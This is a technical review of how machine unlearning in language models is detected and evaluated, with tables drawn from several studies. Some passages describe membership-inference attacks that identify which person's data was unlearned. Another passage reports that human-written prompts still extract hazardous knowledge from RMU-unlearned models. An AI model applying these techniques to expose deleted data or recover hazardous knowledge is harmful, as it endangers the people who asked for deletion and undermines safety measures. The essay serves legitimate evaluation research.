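With 400 texts and a measured AUC of exactly 0.50, the margin is 0.047, so we can be 95% confident that the true AUC for a single hypothesis is below about 0.55. At that bound, up to 9% of answers could still carry a perfectly recognisable mark. Lowering the bound to 0.51 would take about 9,000 texts. To make a claim about all 135 Persona hypotheses at once, the bound for each would have to rise to about 0.60, though the bound on their average is much tighter, as calculated above.

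So the data support Pope and colleagues' claim about Persona that unlearning avoided large effects on values and personality, but they would not support a claim that it had no effects. Any bound on the size of those effects applies only to these descriptions with this judge, because a better combination of descriptions and judge might have a higher AUC on the same texts.

Ferrara's own experiment gives a stronger null result. He asked eight language models whether someone had just altered their internal activity. Over 11,216 paired trials, their answers had an AUC of 0.5007, with an upper bound of 0.5015, where 0.5 is chance. To check that the method could measure this ability, he trained one model to detect such changes, and it scored close to 1 on the same test.

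The planted personas in the audit served a similar purpose, but only for obvious changes. A more useful check would be to give the persona instruction on only a random tenth of the prompts, then on a twentieth, and see when the hypotheses stop passing. This would show what the whole procedure misses, including anything GPT-5 overlooks, which the formulas for the judge's scores don't account for.

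## Can a trained classifier detect unlearning where written descriptions fail?

Unlike the audit's judge, a trained classifier needs no written description. Researchers train a small neural network on many answers labelled "original" or "unlearned", and it learns to use whatever separates the two sets, including patterns nobody could name.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to recognise unlearned models and reported over 90% accuracy, even from responses to unrelated prompts. This need not contradict the audit's near-null result, because accuracy depended heavily on the unlearning method, the model and whether the classifier had access to the model's internal activity. In the case closest to the audit, a text-only classifier was right about 54% of the time.

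### How the classifiers work

Chen and colleagues used four chat models: Zephyr-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi-34B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. They trained the models to unlearn the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP questions, using either RMU or NPO. RMU scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, while NPO makes its original answers less likely.

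They then gave the original and unlearned versions the same prompts. The target prompts were WMDP questions. The unrelated prompts came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects, and UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a detailed summary of the study, describes two kinds of classifier. The first used the text of each answer. A program called LLM2Vec turned the text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a two-layer network learned to sort these lists. The second used pre-logit activations, the last internal values a model computes before it scores the possible next tokens. The researchers recorded these values for every token of an answer, combined them and trained a similar network on the result. Any chatbot user can see the text, but normally only someone who can run the model has access to its activations.

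Both versions answered the same prompts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. We can also compare these accuracies directly with the audit's AUCs. A classifier that outputs only "original" or "unlearned" often gives both texts in a pair the same score, and if each tie counts as half, its AUC equals its accuracy.

### Text and activations

The table gives the results for RMU. The text figures are for MMLU questions, as listed in Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*. The last column gives the highest accuracy in Wizwand's entry for Chen and colleagues. This accuracy presumably comes from activations, since the text classifiers for Llama and Yi did not reach these levels even on target prompts.

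| Model | Accuracy from text, MMLU | Highest accuracy listed |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.68% | 99.87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.87% | 99.58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.90% | 99.45% |
| Yi-34B | 95.77% | 99.93% |

RMU left hardly any usable trace in Zephyr's answers to unrelated questions, although a classifier could almost always detect the change from the model's activations. NPO was much easier to detect from text. According to Paper Notes, a classifier given only text recognised the NPO version of Zephyr with 99 to 100% accuracy in every setting, because NPO had made the model's answers worse in general.

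Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but their evidence is thin. They tested only four models, each from a different developer, and unlearning was slightly easier to detect in the Llama model than in the larger Qwen. The trend rests mainly on the gap between the smallest model, Zephyr, and the largest, Yi, which differ in much more than size.

The answers themselves can look normal. Paper Notes gives the example of a multiple-choice question about spatial clustering algorithms, which the original Yi-34B and its RMU version both answered with "All of the above" and a sensible explanation. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the answers. The RMU version's answers to WMDP questions were clearly unusual by this measure, but its answers to MMLU questions had almost the same range of perplexities as the original's, so a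 simple fluency check on those answers would have missed the change.

### What the classifier has to see in training

Half the classifiers' training data came from WMDP questions and half from MMLU. When Chen and colleagues left out the MMLU half, the classifier for Llama did slightly better on target prompts but lost nearly all its ability on unrelated ones. All these figures are for RMU and text.

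| Model | Training prompts | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP only | 95.49% | 51.83% | 55.21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP and MMLU | 93.24% | 78.87% | 67.60% |
| Yi-34B | WMDP and MMLU | 94.37% | 95.77% | 87.46% |

Unlearning scrambles answers to WMDP questions so obviously that a classifier trained only on those answers doesn't learn subtler signs. Answers to unrelated questions aren't scrambled, so a classifier learns to detect the subtler signs only if its training data includes such answers.

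The MMLU results also slightly overstate how well the classifier would do on unfamiliar material, because its training data included both models' answers to other questions from the same collection. The training data included nothing from UltraChat, so the UltraChat column better indicates how the classifier would do on arbitrary conversations. Its accuracy there was 67.60% for Llama, well above chance but far below 90%. A more elaborate classifier raised this only to 69.57%, so the network's simple design was probably not the main limitation.

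To be useful for investigating an unfamiliar model, a classifier has to work on models it was not trained on, because anyone with labelled answers from a model and its unlearned version already knows that unlearning took place. Chen and colleagues say their activation classifiers generalise strongly across the four models. Paper Notes is more cautious, since the classifier trained on Llama transferred poorly to the others.

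### Where unlearning leaves its trace

To find the source of the signal, Chen and colleagues looked for the main patterns in each layer's activations. They arranged a layer's activations in a matrix A, subtracted the average and computed the singular value decomposition:

A = UΣVᵀ

The first column of V, called SV1, is the direction in which the activations vary most. Multiplying A by SV1 reduces each set of activations to a single number. If the numbers from the unlearned model are systematically higher or lower than those from the original, unlearning has shifted the model's activity along that direction.

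For NPO, the shift was visible in the final layer, which is consistent with how easily the text classifier recognised those models. For RMU, the final layer showed no shift, but the researchers traced the activations back through the model and found one in the feed-forward blocks whose weights RMU had changed. These were in layer 7 of Zephyr and layers 13, 14 and 15 of Yi. The shift appeared even though the prompts were 3,000 MMLU questions unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

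SV1, the direction of greatest variation in the final activations, may have more to do with the subject of the question than with unlearning. A classifier could recognise RMU from a much weaker pattern in these activations, if that pattern reliably separates the models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trace reaches the final layer in a non-linear form, so no single direction captures it. They support this with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map, which placed the two versions of Zephyr in separate regions.

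The map is weak evidence on its own because it was made with supervised UMAP, which uses the labels to pull points with the same label together. Some separation would therefore appear even in data with no real difference. The classifiers' accuracy on new prompts is much better evidence that the final activations differ. The shift in the edited layers is also convincing, because it appears where the method changed the weights.

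### Comparing the classifiers with the audit

The two studies differ in at least five respects.

| | Audit | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for telling the models apart | A description of up to 100 words, written from 20 answers per model | Labelled answers from both models |
| Material examined | Text | Text or activations |
| Unlearning method | The Harry Potter method | RMU or NPO |
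| Model | Llama 2 7B | Four models with 7 to 34 billion weights |
| Unrelated prompts | Personality statements, misconceptions, sentence openings | Exam questions, chatbot conversations |

The clearest evidence comes from comparing text with activations. With the model, method and type of question held fixed, accuracy on the RMU version of Zephyr rose from near chance with text to near perfect with activations. Pope and colleagues' judge was given only text, so the Harry Potter model could also have changed a lot internally with little effect on what it writes. Nobody has yet tested this on that model's activations.

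Detection also varied with the unlearning method. On the same model and the same kinds of prompts, a text classifier nearly always recognised NPO but hardly ever did better than chance with RMU. The comparison didn't hold the strength of the unlearning fixed, so NPO may be easier to detect because of how it works or because the researchers applied more of it. The Harry Potter method differs from both, and its side effects on ordinary text could be smaller or larger than RMU's.

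The experiment isolates the effect of training prompts, but that effect can't explain the audit's result. GPT-5 wrote each description from answers to the same kind of prompts on which the judge later used it, so it avoided the problem of Llama's classifier, which had learned only from target prompts. The kind of unrelated prompt could still matter. The audit found a small effect on BOLD's biographies and none on Persona, while Chen and colleagues used mostly factual exam questions, which may have been better at revealing lost knowledge.

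The four models differ in more than size, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of the other differences. Llama 2 7B is closest in size to Zephyr, the model in which unlearning is hardest to detect.

The difference between using labelled examples and using a written description is the most interesting, but also the least settled. GPT-5's instructions favoured content over style, whereas LLM2Vec preserves habits of style that a classifier can use. But Chen and colleagues had no judge working from descriptions, and Pope and colleagues trained no classifier, so neither study measured how much was lost by using descriptions.

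The 54% for Zephyr shows that labelled examples don't guarantee success. The 79% for Llama shows that a classifier can find a substantial difference in text after fairly subtle unlearning, but not that a written description would have missed it. Without a comparison on the same texts, we don't know how far the audit's AUCs are below the best possible ones.

That comparison would take little extra work, because Pope and colleagues generated between 16,000 and 82,000 texts for each combination of intervention and prompt bank, enough to train a small classifier. If the classifier also stayed near 50% on Persona, the Harry Potter model's answers there would probably be almost unchanged. If it reached 80%, the written descriptions would be the main reason the audit found nothing. Either result would apply only to side effects.

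Pope and colleagues rounded both models' weights to 8 bits to save memory, which may also have made the audit less sensitive to very small changes. They did not report how the results would differ without the rounding.

### Finding out what a model forgot

Someone who knows that a model has undergone unlearning may want to know what it was supposed to forget, which could matter a good deal for privacy. If a company removes a person's medical history from a model at that person's request, a trace of the removal could draw attention to that person.

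As an extension of their study, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from simple statistics of a model's outputs, whether a given piece of data was among the material to be forgotten. Its accuracy was above 70%.

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. According to *FUMA*, their own version of the paper, they made copies of Llama 2 7B that had each unlearned the answer to a single question. They gave an attacker one copy and five candidate questions. The attacker had to pick the question whose answer had been unlearned, without seeing the correct answers.

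The table gives the share of 101 models for which each attack ranked the right question first. The "loss" measures how low a probability the model assigns to a piece of text.

| Attack | Access required | Right on first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 0.200 |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Text | 0.225 |
| Highest loss on the question | Token probabilities | 0.198 |
| Lowest loss over several sampled answers | Token probabilities | 0.227 |
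| Largest change in loss from the original model | Token probabilities of both models | 0.493 |
| Largest gradient | Weights | 0.405 |
| Largest LoRA ratio | Weights, with the added ones kept separate | 0.990 |

Chance could easily explain GPT-4's results, even though one of the five answers was to the unlearned question. The models had replaced the forgotten answer with a plausible one, and GPT-4 did not have the original model's answers for comparison. A convincing wrong answer can therefore hide unlearning from a reader even on a target prompt.

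Loss alone also failed, because some questions are harder to predict than others. Unlearning may make a question less probable but still leave it more probable than its neighbours. Subtracting the original model's loss removes most of this problem, which is why the success rate rose to about half.

The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Deepak and colleagues think that unlearning creates a sharp local bump in the loss around the forgotten question, where small changes to the weights have unusually large effects. Their measurements support this. Before unlearning, the curvature of the loss at the target question was about the same as elsewhere, with a difference of −0.008 standard deviations, but after unlearning the difference was 0.240 standard deviations.

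The most successful attack makes use of the way they trained the models. LoRA, a common way to save memory, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. For each candidate question q, the attacker computes:

score(q) = size of the gradient in the added weights / size of the gradient in the original weights

Dividing by the second quantity corrects for questions that produce large gradients everywhere. With 1,000 candidates instead of five, this attack still had a success rate of 0.98, whereas the loss-based attack's success rate fell to zero. It also worked without a short list. The attacker first ranked topics, kept the top three and then ranked all the questions in them. This found the unlearned question among 2,878 possibilities in 27 of 30 models.

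The 99% figure requires an attacker to know which weights the developer added, and a developer can merge those weights into the rest of the model before releasing it. With only the gradients in the original weights, the success rate was 32.7%. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to training that changes all the weights, because the number of added weights made no difference, but they did not test this. They also trained each model on its one question 600 times, because shorter training tended to leave the answer in place. They considered four unlearning methods but used only gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text for the main experiments.

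Still, the gap between 0.99 and 0.20 shows how much an evaluation can depend on access. The results also suggest a trade-off, because when the researchers trained for longer or removed more questions on the same topic, the forgotten material stood out more clearly in the gradients. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, likewise warn that unlearning can expose more about the removed texts, enough for an attacker to try to reconstruct them.

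### Reading the subject of training from activations

A written description can also succeed if its writer has access to activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gave a language model such access and asked it to work out what another model had been trained on.

The researchers ran the original and changed models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training. At each of the five positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer across the texts. They then translated each average difference into words using the model's vocabulary. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary".

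They also added the difference back into the changed model's activity, which exaggerated the effect of training. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers exaggerated this effect and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about cat coffee.

GPT-5 received these clues and could also question both models. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as similar systems that could only ask questions, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. So part of the audit's difficulty may come from the information GPT-5 had, more than from the use of written descriptions.

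The study did not test unlearning. All 33 of its models had learned something new: 20 were trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and the remaining one was the model that learned to like cats. The trace seems to come from training on many texts with a common subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of it, but in some cases the model also learned less of the intended material.

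It is therefore an open question whether the method would work on unlearned models, and the answer probably depends on how they were unlearned. RMU's random direction probably wouldn't translate into words about biology or chemistry, and a retain term might weaken the trace as mixing did. The Harry Potter method seems a better candidate, because it has no retain term and its training text was the books. If words like "wizard" turned up in the activation differences, an investigator could identify the subject without asking the model about the books.

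### Altered models can keep their knowledge

None of these detectors measures whether the target knowledge is still in the model. Chen and colleagues labelled every model that had gone through unlearning as "unlearned", however well it had worked. A classifier trained on those labels learns to recognise the effects of the procedure, and a failed attempt may be just as recognisable as a successful one.

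A classifier could correctly identify a model as unlearned every time even though the knowledge remained in its weights. Activations identified the RMU version of Zephyr with almost perfect accuracy, yet *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which studied the same model and method, found that the unlearning was mostly shallow. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examined weights that encode particular concepts in two other models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed those weights and mainly stopped the models from using them, whereas disabling the weights directly did remove the knowledge.

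## Which model should an unlearned model be indistinguishable from?

The audit and the trained classifiers both compared an unlearned model with the model it was made from. Being unable to tell two models apart can be a good or bad result, depending on which models they are and what the prompts are about.

| Compared with | Prompts | What an AUC near 0.5 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Unrelated | The unlearning preserved the model's other behaviour. This is no evidence about removal. |
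| Original model | Target | The unlearning failed. |
| Retrained reference model | Unrelated | The unlearning preserved other behaviour about as well as retraining would have. |
| Retrained reference model | Target | The model answers like one that never saw the material. |

The near-null result for the Harry Potter model belongs in the first row. Every row assumes a judge good enough to notice a difference. The second row also has an exception, because if the original model never memorised somebody's phone number, unlearning need not change its answers about that number.

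A company that receives a deletion request can check the first two rows together. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose this as a way to give the person who asked some evidence that the company acted. For each answer in the training data, the company computes:

G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

where p is the probability that each model gives to the token. If unlearning makes the tokens of a deleted answer about a tenth as likely, G is about 2.3, while for an answer that should stay it ought to be near zero. The evidence is the AUC with which G separates deleted answers from retained ones. Of eleven unlearning methods, three mostly fell below the required AUC of 0.95. One was gradient ascent, presumably because it makes nearly everything less likely.

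A large gap shows that the company changed the model's behaviour on the right data, but it doesn't show how much the model still knows. Researchers usually define that by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data.

### The formal definition

Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. The definition therefore compares two procedures, each of which could produce many models: training on everything and then unlearning the forget set, and training from scratch without that set.

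Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, call an unlearning method (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible weights:

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

P(unlearned model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in R) + δ

The first parameter, ε, limits how much more likely one procedure can be than the other to produce a given kind of model. The second, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two procedures are equivalent, which researchers call exact unlearning. For neural networks, the only known way to do this is to retrain all or part of the model.

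The definition also has a meaning as a test. Suppose somebody hands a tester a model and asks whether it was unlearned or retrained. A true positive is an unlearned model that the tester calls unlearned, and a false positive is a retrained model that the tester calls unlearned. Whatever method the tester uses, and however much computing power:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a tester who mistakes 5% of retrained models for unlearned ones can correctly identify at most 1.105 × 5% + 1% ≈ 6.5% of unlearned models. Guessing would identify 5%. Applying this limit at every false positive rate, and again with the retrained and unlearned models swapped, gives a maximum AUC of about 0.53.

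The inequality can also be used to calculate a lower limit on ε from a successful test. If a tester identified half the unlearned models with 5% false positives, then with the same δ, ε must be at least log(0.49 / 0.05), or about 2.3. An unsuccessful test may only mean that the tester was not very good. Triantafillou and colleagues make this point about their own evaluation, for a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to make an age-guessing program forget some people's photographs. For each photograph, Triantafillou and colleagues tried many simple tests and kept the largest ε that any of them gave.

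Although the definition is about weights, they compared the models' outputs on the deleted photographs because a network has too many weights to compare directly.

### Why a reference is rarely available

The competition organisers could train many copies of their program with and without the photographs. Nobody can do this with a large language model. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4 once, and the definition requires a collection of retrained models. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer with even one retrained model would have no use for the unlearned model, because the retrained one already meets the deletion request.

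Developers can reduce the compute needed for retraining by splitting the training data, training a separate model on each part, and combining the models' predictions. To delete a document, they retrain only the model trained on it. Du and colleagues, among others, cite this scheme as exact unlearning. It works better for a single medical record than for Harry Potter, which people quote and discuss so widely on the web that almost every part of the data would contain some of it. Each model also has less data to learn from.

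Researchers have therefore looked for ways to approximate the comparison. One is to run the whole experiment at a scale where retraining is affordable.

### U-LiRA

Hayes and colleagues use a test called U-LiRA to judge whether a model unlearned a particular example or never saw it. They train many "shadow models" that imitate the model under test. Some learn the example and then unlearn it, and others never see it. For each shadow model, they take the probability p it assigns to the correct answer and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), so that the values roughly follow a bell curve. They fit one curve to the values from models that unlearned the example and another to the values from models that never saw it, then check which curve better fits the value for the model under test.

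If the "unlearned" curve is centred on 2 and the "never seen" curve on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 1.5 is about 2.7 times as likely under "unlearned". The test would give a 73% probability that the model once learned the example.

Earlier tests used a single rule for all examples, which works poorly because some examples are easy for a model to guess without having seen them and others are nearly impossible. On image classifiers, the best of the older tests was right less than 55% of the time against the two most successful unlearning methods, which looks like near-perfect forgetting. U-LiRA's accuracy exceeded 50% by two to three times as much.

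Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers and made 10,240 unlearned versions of them, even though they reduced the computation by reusing each model to test many examples. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that the original procedure, which requires new unlearning and retraining runs for every example, would be computationally infeasible in most cases.

For language models, Hayes and colleagues reduced the computation by repeating only the last stage of training. They started every shadow model from the same PaLM 2 model and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, with or without 300 extra examples. The extra examples were random strings, invented private details such as Jane Doe's salary, and false answers, such as that the moon is made partly of cheddar. They report a total of 2,400 models, but their description seems to imply 160: 20 that never saw the extra examples,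 20 that did, and 120 unlearned versions.

U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private details and the false answers. For random strings, one unlearning method worked well after two passes through the data, but after ten the strings were as easy to identify as before unlearning, because the model now assigned them a much lower probability than a model that had never seen them would. The formal definition counts this as a failure, just as it does when a method unlearns too little.

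These results concern knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning. They are weak evidence about facts a model learned in its main training, where training each shadow model would take as much compute as training the real one. The tests themselves also introduce some error. *SMI* (2026) applied several tests of this family to fully retrained models, for which the right verdict is known, and concluded that even a well-trained test can do this.

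### U-LiRA+ and the choice of texts

Du and colleagues found another problem when they applied U-LiRA to text: ordinary texts are so similar that a model often predicts an unseen one as confidently as one from its training data. If a test can hardly distinguish training texts from unseen ones before unlearning, its failure to distinguish them afterwards isn't evidence that the unlearning worked.

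U-LiRA+ uses texts whose assigned labels a model could only predict by having memorised them. It fine-tunes a model to classify comments and deliberately gives some of them the wrong label, such as labelling "I love this movie so much!" a negative review. A model that never saw the mislabelled comment will almost always give the correct label.

In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to remove such texts from a model with 1.3 billion weights. The table gives the share of removed texts that each test identified at a threshold that would wrongly flag only 0.1% of unseen texts.

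| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | 21.01% | 1.63% |
| U-LiRA+ | not stated | 17.23% |

For comparison, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 would allow at most about 1.1%. The unlearning came close to that standard on the older test, but the newer test implies an ε of about 5. Du and colleagues also report that more than 70% of unlearned texts could still be identified at this error rate, presumably in their worst settings. Models retrained from scratch did pass.

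The 17% result shows that the method can leave a text detectable even when an easier test suggests that almost nothing remains. Mislabelled texts are a deliberately hard case, so 17% is not an estimate for the average deletion request.

Even retraining can compromise privacy. When Du and colleagues gave an attacker access to the model before and after retraining, the attacker could identify more than 27 deleted texts with only one mistake.

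### DCUE and the public starting model

Miao and colleagues avoid retraining. Many companies start from a public model such as Llama and fine-tune it on private data. If a customer later asks the company to delete something, the public model already serves as a model that never saw it. But the public model never saw the rest of the company's data either, so it will differ from a properly retrained model for that reason too.

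Their measure, DCUE, tries to subtract this second difference. It works in four steps:

1. For each question in the forget set, a language model picks out the words that carry the answer. In "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling", these are the author's name.
2. The tester records how probable the public model and the unlearned model each consider those words, and measures the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
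3. The tester does the same for similar questions that neither model was trained on. Any gap here must come from the rest of the company's data.
4. The tester subtracts the second gap from the first and converts the result to a p-value. A value near 1 means that the unlearned model looks like one that never saw the deleted data.

If the gap is 0.30 on the forget set and 0.10 on the unseen questions, the corrected gap is 0.20.

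The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on invented authors' biographies, after attempts to remove 10% of the data.

| Model | DCUE score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no unlearning | 1.01 × 10⁻³³ |
| Gradient ascent | 6.96 × 10⁻³¹ |
| NPO | 4.43 × 10⁻³¹ |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 1.37 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Retrained without the data | 1.00 |

SimNPO and the model with no unlearning both score practically zero, although SimNPO's score is over a thousand times as large. Miao and colleagues conclude that none of the six methods they tried came close to complete unlearning.

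That conclusion looks right for these models, but the scores are a poor measure of anything in between. A p-value depends on both the number of questions and the size of the gap. When the forget set was 2% of the data instead of 10%, the model with no unlearning scored 1.62 × 10⁻⁸, although it retained just as much. A high p-value from a small forget set would also be weak evidence that two models are equivalent, for the same reasons that apply to the audit's null result.

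Miao and colleagues checked their correction against real retrained models, using 100 random sets of unseen questions. The two agreed almost perfectly, with one outlier in 200 comparisons for a small model and none for Llama 2. But they checked only the two extremes, a model with no unlearning and a fully retrained one. Nobody has shown that subtracting one gap from the other gives the right answer for partly unlearned models, which are the hard cases.

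DCUE could not have been used on the Harry Potter model. Llama 2 learned about Harry Potter in its main training, so no earlier public version had learned English but not Harry Potter.

### Identical outputs, different weights

All these methods compare outputs, and a system can produce the right outputs without having lost any knowledge. Tiwary and colleagues' own remedy is an extreme example. They have the original model draft each answer, use the unlearned model to check the draft for deleted material, and reject any draft that contains it. By their measures, this system leaks no more about the deletions than a retrained model does, even though the original model still has all its knowledge.

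Lee and colleagues showed that the problem remains when there is only one model. Their bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly after learning to copy the English-only reference almost perfectly.

A third model in the experiment started with random weights and was trained to copy the same reference on the same texts. Its outputs therefore ended up nearly the same as the bilingual model's, although it had never learned Korean.

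All three models had about 100 million weights. The bilingual one had trained on a billion tokens of each language. In the relearning test, each model received up to 500 steps of training on Korean, about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean the bilingual model had originally seen. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step) can make a model look more resistant to relearning than it is, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test at ten rates and, at every point, plotted the best result any rate had achieved.

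The formerly bilingual model improved steeply from the start. The model that began with random weights and the reference model both improved slowly, and their curves stayed close together. The order was the same at every learning rate and in a second experiment, where models of about 300 million weights had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The third model rules out the most obvious objection, that copying a reference itself makes a model quick to learn Korean. Both copies had the same teacher and very similar outputs, but they started from different weights. The bilingual model's weights must therefore have kept something useful for learning Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

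This model would pass the comparison in the last row of the first table, because a judge's AUC would be near 0.5 even on Korean prompts.

It would not satisfy the formal definition, however, because that definition applies to weights. Further training is a calculation that starts from a model's weights, so if nobody could tell unlearned weights from retrained ones, nobody could tell the two models apart after 500 more steps either. The weakness is the usual shortcut of checking the definition only on outputs. A relearning test is one way to check a little more of it.

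### The cost of starting again

As a possible remedy, a developer can first suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed one. The new model learns only what appears in the suppressed model's outputs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, such copies relearned the unwanted knowledge far more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

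This is nearly as expensive as retraining, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights without replacing them entirely. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The damaged model then learns to copy the suppressed one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the material it should keep, or goes through the training data once.

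More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much computation.

UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining without dangerous material requires someone to find that material throughout the data.

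Saving a fifth to two-fifths of the computation needed for retraining is useful, but unlearning was attractive because it promised to save nearly all of it. If the same proportion held for Llama 2, the procedure would take at least 110,000 GPU-hours, whereas the Harry Potter unlearning took about one. Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and each distillation step runs the teacher as well as the student, so the real saving may be smaller.

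UNDO's results were less impressive on an existing model. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, the model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but its score on general exam questions was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and exam performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since the copying stage used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

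### Relearning compared with a reference

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) compared how fast unlearned image generators and a retrained reference learn a forgotten class. They made some models forget the digit 1 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and others forget men's faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then trained each model for 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images and measured the increase in the forgotten class's share of the images it generated. They divided this by the increase for the reference, which had never seen the class, so a score of 1 means that the model relearns exactly as fast as the reference.

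The table includes three of their methods. Gradient surgery trains on the retained images but removes the part of each step that would also affect the forgotten images. UNO, their own method, adds a term to the loss that keeps the effects on retained and forgotten images separate. The AUC column shows how well an attacker could tell the forgotten class's training images from new images of the same class.

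| Forgotten class | Method | Attacker's AUC | Relearning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | None (original model) | 0.484 | not tested |
| Digit 1 | Gradient ascent | 0.507 | 0.000 |
| Digit 1 | Gradient surgery | 0.467 | 0.288 |
| Digit 1 | UNO | 0.480 | 0.270 |
| Men's faces | None (original model) | 0.502 | not tested |
| Men's faces | Gradient surgery | 0.506 | 1.329 |
| Men's faces | UNO | 0.503 | 1.357 |

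The attacker did no better than chance on any of these models, including the two originals, which had been trained on the images. Because the attack fails even on the original models, it cannot show whether unlearning worked. The relearning scores, however, differ widely. The models that had unlearned men's faces relearned them faster than the reference model learned them, and Mandal and Gottwald conclude that information about the faces was still in the weights.

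They take the low scores for the digit 1 as successful removal, which is more doubtful. Gradient ascent scored zero, but it also left the model unable to generate any recognisable digits, and a broken model will be slow to relearn anything. The other two methods left the model working, but a model from which the digit had simply been removed should relearn it about as fast as the reference, with a score near 1. A score of 0.27 suggests that unlearning made the digit harder to relearn, so the model still differs from one that never saw it.

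These scores come from a single run, with 128 generated images per measurement. Mandal and Gottwald compared each unlearned model with only one reference, so it is unclear how far apart two references trained from different random weights would be.

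## Which tests show whether the knowledge is still there?

Most unlearned language models cannot be compared with a version retrained without the removed data, because no such version exists. Testers therefore have to look for the removed knowledge in the model itself. Finding it shows that it was not fully removed, provided the test could not have supplied the answer. A negative result rules out only the kinds of memory that the test can detect. Multiple-choice quizzes detect the fewest kinds, while further training and measurements inside the model detect more.

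### Direct questions and chance accuracy

The best-known quiz is WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and a score of 30% to knowing about 7%. Over all 4,157 questions, the margin of error is around one percentage point, so a score of exactly 25% suggests that the model used real knowledge for at most one or two answers in a hundred.

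A near-chance score on WMDP means almost the opposite of the near-chance score in the audit. Pope and colleagues' judge scored near 0.5 because it could barely tell the Harry Potter model from the original on unrelated prompts. A model that used to do well on WMDP and now scores 25% has changed a great deal on target prompts, and a judge could probably tell its answers to those prompts from the original's. Successful unlearning should produce both results, but getting one isn't evidence for the other.

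A chance score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, because the test records only which option the model picked. After RMU, a model may have to guess even if its weights still hold the answer. Deeb and Roger point out that many automated attempts to extract hazardous information from RMU models failed, but prompts written by people still succeeded.

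A score well below 25% would also be suspicious, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if something in it still identifies them.

### How much the questions cover

A quiz also misses any knowledge its questions don't cover. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured this gap for MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget either news articles or the Harry Potter books. Their software, LUCID, extracted 24,763 single facts from the news articles and 41,123 from the books, such as that Harry Potter attends Hogwarts. MUSE's 100 questions covered 0.78% of the news facts and 7.11% of the book facts, even under a generous count that included any fact whose two subjects both appeared in the questions.

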